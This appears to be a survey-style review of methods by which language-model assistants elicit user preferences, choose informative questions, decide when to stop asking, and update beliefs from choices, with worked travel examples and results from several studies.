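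For each new case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the user would say yes. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the user said yes and 0.2 if the user said no. Li and colleagues measured how far this score rose above GPT-4's score before it had any information about the user. They also tracked the rise minute by minute, which favored methods that learned quickly.

Interviews improved the predictions for all three subjects, although for email addresses only the invented examples made a statistically significant difference. The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on every subject, but the group judging bread theft was too small to confirm the difference for that subject. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

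Some participants did not know their own rules. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". The drop may be partly noise, but the people who wrote the privacy statements also later made decisions that contradicted them. The examples may have worked best for this subject because users can judge an invented address without having to work out a rule.

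An interviewer could also change the preferences it is trying to discover, for instance by raising considerations the user had never thought of. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often interviewed participants and paragraph writers said yes to each new case, and found similar rates. This check would miss changes that cancel out, for example if the questions made some people more lenient about bread theft and others stricter.

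Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing invented people. Roughly the same methods worked for these simulated users as for real participants in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the one about bread theft. Most later research on choosing questions relies on simulated users, so its results may not hold for real people, especially on moral questions.

### Expected information gain

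GATE leaves it to GPT-4 to judge which question is most informative. Expected information gain makes this a calculation. It is the uncertainty in the system's belief about the user now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) · H(θ | q, y)

Here q is the question, y is a possible answer, θ is again the user's preferences, and the sum runs over all possible answers. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, calculated by adding up p × log₂(1/p) for each probability p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. In the GATE experiment, people's answers to the test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the entropy of a question that 77% of people answer one way and 23% the other.

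Suppose a new user of a travel assistant puts either price or speed first, and wants either a window or an aisle seat. If the assistant assigns equal probability to the four possible types of user, the entropy is two bits.

| Question | What the answer leaves | Average entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Price or speed?", always answered correctly | Two types, whichever answer comes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
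| "Do you want speed first and a window seat?", always answered correctly | One type after a yes (25% of the time), three after a no (75%) | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| "Price or speed?", answered correctly 80% of the time | Two types at 40% each and two at 10% each | 1.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

A question that splits users evenly is the most informative when people answer reliably, but a small share of wrong answers cancels that advantage. Travellers would have to answer "Price or speed?" correctly about 97% of the time for it to match the reliable question with the uneven split. Many would not, because their preference depends on the trip. An assistant may therefore learn more from a narrow question that people can answer than from a broad one that splits them evenly.

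The same quantity can be calculated from the answers:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(θ) · H(y | q, θ)

This is the uncertainty about the user's answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the user's preferences. For the unreliable version of "Price or speed?", the answer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the traveller's type would still leave 0.72 bits, because the traveller answers wrongly one time in five, so the difference is again 0.28 bits. This form is often easier to use, because a multiple-choice question has only a few answers while a person could have any number of preferences.

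Expected information gain doesn't depend on what the information is for. The answer to "Window or aisle?" also provides a full bit, but it doesn't help choose between a cheap flight and a fast one. *VISTA* (2026), which predicts people's answers to surveys, therefore scores each question by how much it should reveal about the answers the system needs to predict. *GUIDE* (2026) scores questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the user's ranking of the options on offer. People can also make this judgement. For the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), GPT-5 drafted three questions for each part of a decision, and two researchers rated whether the answers could make a meaningful difference to the recommendation.

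### Estimating the gain with a language model

The calculation is easy for four types of traveller, but nobody can list every preference a real user might have. An LLM can suggest what the user might want, propose questions, and estimate how someone with given preferences would answer them.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tests this in online shopping. The user wants one of ten similar products, such as phone cases, and the system starts by treating all ten as equally likely. GPT-4 writes eight yes-or-no questions and judges which answers fit each product's description. The system then works out how many products each answer would leave, and asks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about which one the user wants (the lowest expected entropy). Across 150 shopping tasks, the system did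 better after three questions than two ordinary ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four.

GPT-4 also simulated the shoppers, with the right product in its prompt. The method assumes that the product a person wants determines how they answer every question. That is reasonable for a question like whether the cable should be ten feet long, but much less so for questions of taste.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) allowed for less predictable answers and tested their system, OPEN, on real people. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program keeps a probability distribution over how much weight the reader gives each feature. From all possible comparisons between two articles with two features each, it picks the one with the highest expected information gain.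 GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question with two sample articles, and the program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to update the distribution based on the reader's choice.

About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between two New York Times articles 15 times. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than the comparisons GPT-4 wrote by itself. Given the same answers, the separate program also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 seems to have had trouble both asking questions and using the answers. One participant who used GPT-4 without OPEN complained that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept repeating a question.

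Handa and colleagues also asked users to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. A ranking leaves out the strength of preferences. If someone ranks science first, then politics, business and sport, we still can't tell whether they would choose an article about science and sport over one about politics and business. The comparisons let the program estimate how strong each preference is without asking directly.

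OPEN can ask only for comparisons, and its ten features stay fixed throughout the conversation. *GUIDE* extends it to other types of question and lets the LLM propose new features while the user is talking.

### Beliefs that contradict the user's answers

A list of ten features can leave out much of a person's taste in films, though it may be enough for news articles. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) instead has the LLM describe possible preferences in words. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that expected information gain comes from.

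The simplest way to get such descriptions is to put all the user's past answers in the prompt and ask the LLM what the user might want. But the LLM often suggests things the answers have already ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues show this with Twenty Questions, a game in which the player tries to identify something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. After the answers established that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, GPT-4o-mini suggested 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

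An LLM can make suggestions that contradict a user's earlier answers, and this becomes more common as the conversation goes on. One reason is that it writes likely continuations without checking each suggestion against each answer. In a conversation about civil rights, for example, it may suggest Rosa Parks even if an earlier answer rules her out. Choudhury and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Information in a prompt seems to help mainly by showing the LLM which familiar task it faces, but the LLM could not have learned a stranger's preferences in training. Good questions also ask about different things, so the LLM has to combine many unrelated facts.

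The suggestions are also too narrow. When the researchers asked an LLM 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, it mostly returned the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. A system that used these frequencies as probabilities would be far too confident.

BED-LLM deals with both problems by repeating the following steps:

1. The LLM writes a varied list of candidates in one go. In the game these are possible targets, and for film recommendations they are descriptions of a user's taste.
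2. For each candidate, the LLM estimates how probable the user's past answers would be if that candidate were right. The system drops the candidate if any of those answers has a probability below 20%. It treats the remaining candidates as equally likely and carries over those that still fit from the previous round.
3. The LLM proposes several multiple-choice questions, 15 in the game and eight for films.
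4. For every pairing of a question with a candidate, the LLM gives the probability of each possible answer. The system uses these to calculate the expected information gain of each question.
5. The system asks the question with the highest gain and adds the answer to its record.

The calculation uses the second formula, which starts from the uncertainty about the answer. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with invented numbers for a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley.

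| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if the target were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The system can't predict the answer to the question about metal, but the answer would reveal almost nothing, because the system couldn't predict it even if it knew that the target was Obama. Several earlier methods assume that each candidate determines the answer, which amounts to using only the first column of numbers, so they would rate this question nearly as highly as the one about Europe. An assistant that chose questions this way might ask about a user's favourite ice cream when recommending a film, even though the answer wouldn't help it choose one.

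Choudhury and colleagues tested six LLMs on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, with an LLM giving the answers. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply telling the LLM to ask questions. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasons in writing before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
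| Picks the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without the filtered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows how much it matters to filter out contradictory candidates. When they were left in, choosing questions by information gain worked worse for animals and things than choosing them without any calculation.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film recommendations, which are harder to score than a game with one right answer. They used 200 simulated users. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a description of each user's taste based on a real person's film ratings. Another LLM played each user, answering five multiple-choice questions in line with the description and rating ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of an LLM that asked its questions directly, although asking directly was more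 competitive here than in the game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than asking directly.

No person saw these recommendations. The simulated users answered from a paragraph of consistent preferences, and few real people could answer that consistently. To account for some of this difference, the researchers also used different LLMs as the questioner and the user. BED-LLM kept its advantage, most clearly when the two LLMs came from different model families.

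BED-LLM is also slow. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for asking directly. It considers only one question at a time, so it can miss a question that reveals little by itself but leads to a better one.

### Training a model to ask

A developer can avoid the delay by doing the calculation during training. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trains models on Twenty Questions with 1,000 targets in 20 categories. The model produces eight continuations from a given point in a game. Each continuation earns a reward for the expected information gain of its next question and for a correct guess within three turns, and loses points for each turn without a correct guess. Training then makes the continuations with above-average rewards more likely.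 The researchers leave out the reward for information gain in the first half of training because the untrained model rarely makes a specific guess.

Researchers trained 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and tested both on animals and plants, which were not among the training categories.

| Model and category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
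| 7 billion, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7 billion, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14 billion, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but raised the larger model's by only a few points. Hartmann and colleagues used their own version of BED-LLM, which made the larger model worse at identifying animals. Choudhury and colleagues had found no such drop with any of their models, so the method's performance may depend heavily on the LLM and on how a developer implements it.

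It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better questions. After training, the smaller model also made specific guesses earlier, which helps in a game that ends with a correct guess. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested the models on MediQ, in which an LLM plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The smaller model committed to wrong answers less often, but the larger one did so slightly more often. Skill at Twenty Questions therefore seems to carry over only a little to MediQ. They did not test the models on users' preferences.

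*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google, 2025) trains a model to ask about a person's taste in films. The researchers start with a complete profile of someone's taste. One profile lists action and fantasy among the favourite genres, silly humour, the director Steven Spielberg and little interest in animated musicals. An LLM sorts these facts from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then remove the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each removal produces a training example, in which the model is given the remaining facts and has to produce the question that would recover the missing one.

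In the test, the model started with an empty profile and could ask a simulated user up to ten questions. The profile it built was then scored against the original with ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of overlap in wording that run from 0 to 1. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model usually asked about broad subjects such as genre and decade first, then directors and tone, and finally details such as special effects.

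This order makes for a natural conversation, but it comes from how the researchers sorted the facts, not from a calculation of which order reveals the most. The model might learn more from a question about special effects than from one about genre if most users like the same genres. The scores also depend on the simulated user, whose profile has much the same categories as the profiles the model trained on, so the model may have partly learned how these profiles are laid out. Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not measure whether the fuller profiles led to better film recommendations.

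### Carrying the answers over to new tasks

An assistant's questions are more useful if it can reuse the answers. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns a conversation with the user into a short list of written rules. CLIPR starts with a few examples of requests it might receive, each with several acceptable responses. A user who asks for a drink with a sandwich, for instance, might get iced green tea, water or coffee. The LLM looks for ways the responses differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about those the conversation has not yet settled. The examples keep its questions relevant to the decisions it will have to make, although it does not calculate information gain.

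Writing the rules can introduce errors. In CLIPR's user study, one participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., and the resulting rule was to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. Under that rule, someone who finishes lunch at noon couldn't have coffee at 1 p.m., which the original request allowed. But a user can read and correct such a rule more easily than a probability distribution over thousands of possible preferences.

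CLIPR also tracks how often its decisions are right. If accuracy falls unexpectedly, the LLM assesses whether a gap in the rules caused the drop, and may ask the user another question. CLIPR accepts a revised rule only if the new list of rules does at least as well as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision. This makes one confusing answer less likely to spoil rules that already worked.

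Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the system on three collections of ambiguous tasks, with several LLMs. The table shows the average share of decisions that matched the preferred one. CIPHER is an earlier method that learns from the user's corrections, and its figures are for the better of its two versions.

| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
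| Examples with the correct answers | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| CIPHER | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

CLIPR had the highest average on all three, though its lead on AmbiK and Housekeep was small compared with the differences between LLMs. It needed up to 96% fewer LLM calls than methods that learn from constant feedback. The rules also worked on unfamiliar kinds of task without further questions. Other LLMs could use them unchanged with little loss of accuracy, so a user could in principle keep their rules when switching assistants.

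These figures come from feedback that the researchers simulated using the datasets' correct answers. Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people, and CLIPR again did better than the methods they compared it with. Participants rated CLIPR as less effort than having the model learn from constant feedback.

CLIPR uses few questions, but the user must accept or reject every decision and name the right one after a rejection. This is a small burden when the decision is about a drink, but someone who flies four times a year would need years to give enough feedback on flights to reveal a faulty rule. The system also assumes that preferences stay the same, so it may treat a change of mind as a mistake in its rules.

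## When should the model stop asking and decide?

A question can be informative and still not be worth asking. The value of information is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Here b(θ) is the system's belief, U(θ, a) is again the utility of action a for a user with preferences θ, and b′ is the belief after answer y:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

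VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(b′) − V(b)

The system should ask only if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking. Otherwise it should commit to the best action.

In the earlier example, there are four equally likely types of traveller, who put either price or speed first and want either a window or an aisle seat. The assistant must choose between a cheap flight and a fast one. If the right flight is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.2, choosing now is worth 0.6 on average.

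| Question | Information gain | Expected utility after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Price or speed?", always answered correctly | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| "Window or aisle?", always answered correctly | 1 bit | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Do you want speed first and a window seat?", always answered correctly | 0.81 bits | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Price or speed?", answered correctly 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.84 | 0.24 |

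The unreliable question about price or speed has a much lower expected information gain than the narrow one, but it is more useful because everything the model learns from the answer is relevant to choosing a flight.

The value of asking also depends on the stakes. If the assistant is 95% sure that the traveller puts price first, booking the cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.96, and a perfect answer would add 0.04. If asking lowers utility by 0.05, the assistant should book without asking. If every outcome mattered ten times as much, the same answer would add 0.4, and the assistant should ask.

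### Estimating the value with an LLM

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an LLM supply the numbers for this calculation. At each turn, the system does the following:

1. The LLM writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
2. For each question, it predicts how users with different preferences would answer. The system weights these predictions by its current belief to get the probability of each answer.
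3. The system adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the LLM estimates the user's preferences again. The system then finds the best action under the new belief.
4. It averages the resulting utilities over the possible answers, then subtracts the utility of acting now and the cost of the question.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, the system asks it and starts again. If not, it acts.

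Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Two form a mixed-stakes guessing game, in which identifying one of 100 animals earns 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases earns 10. In the third, the system sees five of a user's past flight choices and must pick the best of three new flights. The fourth is an online shopping task from which the researchers removed details such as size and colour.

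They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the LLM decide when to stop, and asking until the LLM's stated confidence reached a threshold. These are GPT-4.1's results on the guessing game. The scores match a total for ten animals and one diagnosis, minus a penalty for the questions asked.

| Method | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score at a cost of 0.01 | Score at a cost of 0.05 |
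|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| LLM judges when to stop | 17.8 | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| 90% confidence threshold | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Fixed number, 10 for each | 10 | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Fixed number, 20 and 10 | 20 | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 11–12 | 8 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

When the penalty per question was lower, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Asking 20 questions about every animal scored slightly higher, but it did badly when the penalty was raised, and a developer can't always know in advance how many questions to ask. On the flight task, the method averaged 1.5 questions and chose as well as a system that always asked four.

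Dong and colleagues count their method as beating or tying the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task, the LLM and the penalty for each question. They seem to treat small losses, such as 14.14 against 14.40, as ties. The clear losses came when the penalty was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the guessing game, the method scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than if it had asked nothing.

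### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold is easier to build, because the system needs only one number for how sure it is. In the flight example, a perfect answer to "Price or speed?" is worth 0.8 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the assistant's first choice is right. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 94%. With stakes ten times as high, it should ask whenever p is below 99.4%. A threshold that works well for one kind of decision will therefore be wrong for decisions with other stakes. A threshold also does not account for whether any remaining question could help.

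Dong and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. A system with a 90% threshold stopped after asking a patient nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information system asked thirteen and got it right. In an animal guessing game, the value-of-information system stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence, while the threshold system asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. The researchers chose these two examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

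The confidence figure also has to be informative, which GPT-4.1's was not in the permission study.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using past cases in which the right answer is known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an early system that does this for LLMs. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The LLM lists four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The LLM then gives each option a probability.

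To decide which options are plausible, the researchers collect about 400 cases and label the right action in each. They record the probability the LLM gave the right action, then set a cutoff low enough for the right action to pass in the desired share of cases. For a target of 85%, the basic method requires it to pass in 341 of the 400. In a new case, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. It acts if only one remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

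This works even if the LLM's probabilities are inaccurate, because a worse LLM leaves more options above the cutoff and the robot asks more often. In one test, the robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes after being told only some of them. Its plans were right 76% of the time, compared with 41% when it never asked. A simpler method with the same success rate asked for help at 72% of steps. This method asked at 58%, which is still a lot for someone who wanted the robot to save them effort.

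Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the LLM to lower the probability of the strongest wrong action when the right one is already above the cutoff. With a 95% target, 9.7% of steps needed help, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) combines conformal prediction with expected information gain. Its image search system commits when few candidates remain and otherwise asks the most informative question.

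*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a chatbot that asks clarifying questions. After each reply, an LLM scores how ambiguous the user's request still is, and the chatbot answers once the score passes a cutoff that the researchers set from past conversations.

These methods offer different guarantees, and the value of information offers one only in a weaker sense.

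| Method | What it promises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo and CoFineLLM | The robot completes at least the chosen share of tasks | New tasks come from the same source as the labelled ones. The person always answers correctly. The text describes all relevant objects, and the robot can carry out its chosen action. |
| Conf-Gen's chatbot | At least the chosen share of conversations reach an unambiguous request before the chatbot answers | New conversations come from the same source as the past ones. A more cautious cutoff does not, on average, make an unambiguous request less likely. The most cautious setting meets the target, if necessary by declining to promise anything. |
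| Value of information | On average, asking leaves the user no worse off than acting at once | The utilities, question costs, beliefs and predicted answers are all correct. |

The requirement that new cases resemble old ones is a serious limitation for a personal assistant, since a new user may have unusual tastes. CoFineLLM still met its target in 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts, but its guarantee doesn't cover such missions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that KnowNo's guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over cases. An assistant could get 85% of decisions right overall with 95% right for four fifths of its users and only 45% right for the rest. The image search system reduces this problem by setting a separate cutoff for each type of query. An assistant could set one for each type of user, but it would need labelled cases for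 every type and some way to tell which type a new user is.

Standard conformal prediction also doesn't account for the stakes. If two flights remain plausible, the assistant asks, even if the traveller would be almost equally happy with either. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds utilities for a cautious decision-maker, who picks the action with the best worst case among the remaining possibilities. For someone who wants the best average result, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no single best way to act on a list of remaining possibilities, because the list doesn't include how probable each one is.

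### Where the numbers come from

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. The researchers valued a diagnosis ten times as highly as identifying an animal, and they gave every question the same penalty, though a user may find the tenth question much more annoying than the first. The utility of a flight is also harder to set than the score in a game, because it depends on the preferences that the assistant is trying to discover.

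The value of an answer can change while the assistant works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents missing information at different points in a task. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. Learning the goal 70% of the way through no longer helped. Details about which data to use stayed useful for longer, until about halfway. An assistant planning a trip should therefore ask what the trip is for before it books a nonrefundable hotel, but it can leave some smaller questions until later.

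The beliefs come from the LLM itself, and errors in them affect both the decision to act and the decision to ask. Suppose travellers are evenly split between price and speed, but the LLM is 95% sure that this one wants the cheap flight. It will value the answer at 0.04 when the real value is 0.4, and will book without asking. The LLM can also overvalue a question. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after each possible answer must average out to the current belief, but an LLM that estimates them afresh may break this rule. If it became 70% sure of "price" after hearing either "window" or "aisle", the worthless seat question would appear to be worth 0.16. Such errors may explain why Gemini did worse than asking nothing when the penalty for each question was high, since with accurate estimates the method should do at least as well on average. Dong and colleagues found that the LLMs' probabilities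 were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

More recent models also have trouble recognising which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs on 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, while a similar fact about vehicle 2 did not. The three models that regularly asked questions discovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar ones that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, produced an unworkable first plan in 58% of tasks, although its plans were nearly optimal when it had all the facts. The models decided for themselves what to ask, so the result doesn't show how well they would do with an explicit calculation.

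Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. A system that simulates its users' answers may therefore overestimate how much users will reveal, and so overestimate the value of asking.

### Questions that pay off together

The method of Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead. Suppose the nonstop flight is right only if the traveller has an interview that afternoon and their employer is paying. Otherwise, the $100 flight is right. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. The right flight is again worth 1 and the wrong one 0.2, so booking the $100 flight now is worth 0.8 on average.

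If the assistant asks only about the employer, a "no" identifies the right flight, and the expected utility is 1. After a "yes", the two flights are equally likely to be right, and the expected utility is 0.6. The average is still 0.8, so the question has no value by itself. The same is true of the question about the interview. Asking both raises the expected utility to 1, or 0.9 after subtracting 0.05 for each question, but an assistant following the one-step rule asks neither.

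Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in their vehicle task. A 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that had only the records, but it did matter to one that had the other missing facts. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the pattern for information gain. One test gives no information about the patient's disease but shows which other tests would be informative. A system has a reason to choose this test if it looks two steps ahead, but not if it looks only one step ahead.

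It is unclear how often this matters in ordinary conversations. When Kriz and colleagues simulated Twenty Questions with GPT-5, choosing the first question by looking three steps ahead left about 18 candidates after three questions, compared with 20 for looking one step ahead. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025), which covers systems that choose what data to collect, likewise reports that one-step rules often perform well. Looking all the way ahead becomes impractical because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every question. But an assistant that considers five questions at a time has only ten pairs to check, and checking them would be enough for it to choose the nonstop flight for the job applicant.

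## What can a model learn from a few choices, edits or examples?

An assistant can also learn from things a user does anyway, such as booking a flight or correcting a draft. The user doesn't have to answer a question, but the assistant has to infer which preference led to the action.

### Updating a belief from choices

Suppose an assistant thinks a new user is equally likely to put price first or speed first. The user then chooses a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one. Price-first travellers would do this 80% of the time. Speed-first travellers would do it 30% of the time, because they are sometimes in no hurry. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the user puts price first:

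(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

If the user makes the same kind of choice again, the assistant repeats the calculation with 0.73 and 0.27 in place of the two 0.5s, and the probability rises to 0.88. If the user then chose a fast flight on the third trip, the probability would fall to 0.67. The order of the three choices doesn't affect the result.

A choice is informative only if the two kinds of traveller would choose differently. If the cheap flight were also the fast one, nearly everyone would take it, and the probability would barely change. The result also depends on the assumed percentages. If the assistant assumed that price-first travellers always take the cheap flight and speed-first travellers never do, one choice would make it permanently certain which kind the user is, even if the user had clicked on the wrong flight.

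### Five rounds of flights

Qiu and colleagues use a flight task with 624 possible users, each with their own hidden weights for features such as price and duration. In each of five rounds, an LLM recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers test the LLM on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

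Most of the eight LLMs tested improved little as they received more evidence. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after one round and 37% after five. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, reaching 58% after five rounds. The ideal assistant, which follows Bayes' rule exactly, was that accurate after one round.

Gemma did no better with more evidence, even after 30 rounds, and telling it to reason step by step made little difference. It had trouble applying preferences as well as inferring them. When the researchers put the ideal assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt, Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

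A formula used the LLMs' inferences about the user to choose flights more accurately than the LLMs did themselves. The researchers asked each LLM to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from these ratings. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini, without any training. In the scoring method of Adams and colleagues, the LLM also supplies the scores and a formula makes the choice.

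### Training on an ideal assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, continuing their training on examples of the task. They did this in two ways, each with 6,240 five-round conversations. In the first, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the second, the examples came from the ideal assistant, which often recommends the wrong flight in the early rounds because it has little evidence.

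Training on the guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, including two tasks it was not trained on.

| Assistant | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels, five rounds | Shopping, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no extra training | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
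| Gemma, trained on ideal guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% | 81% | – |

A likely reason is that the correct answer depends partly on things the model can't know yet. In the example with two kinds of traveller, about a third of users who start with a cheap flight will choose the fast one next time. Training on correct answers therefore teaches the model to recommend the cheap flight in some conversations and the fast one in others, even though the evidence is the same. The ideal assistant would recommend the cheap flight every time, so its guesses show more consistently what the evidence supports. More examples should in principle average out the contradictions, but adding them brought no significant improvement.

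They also ruled out that wrong answers help in themselves, for instance by stopping the model from memorising its examples. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The ideal assistant's starting belief mattered less. Gemma still reached 66% after training on the guesses of an ideal assistant that started from the opposite of Gemma's own assumptions about users.

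The shopping results are the most encouraging for real assistants. The products and descriptions came from a real online shop, and there was no ideal assistant to imitate because nobody could easily list every preference a shopper might have. A model trained only on flights still chose better products. Training directly on shopping data worked even better, at 84% for Gemma, but a developer would need such data for every kind of decision.

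### How people compare

People found the flight task hard too. Qiu and colleagues had 720 people play the assistant for a sample of the simulated users. The participants' accuracy rose from 39% after one round to 47% after five, which is below Gemini's and well below the trained models'. When they had little evidence, they tended to use simple rules, such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

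A separate group of 500 people played the user. They rated how much they cared about each feature, then chose a flight in each of five rounds. Their choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time, although the researchers asked them to choose consistently. The trained models and the ideal assistant did worse with these people than with simulated users, because no assistant can reliably predict choices that contradict the chooser's own preferences.

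Untrained models did surprisingly well with human users from the start, but did not improve over the rounds. Untrained Gemma was right about 60% of the time with human users, compared with 37% with simulated users. Most people wanted cheap flights, so an assistant that assumed this was often right without learning anything. The models trained on ideal guesses improved with each round, but overtook untrained models only in some model families. Their advantage was larger for people who chose consistently. It would probably also be larger for people with unusual tastes, since untrained Gemma did worse the further a simulated user's preferences were from its assumptions.

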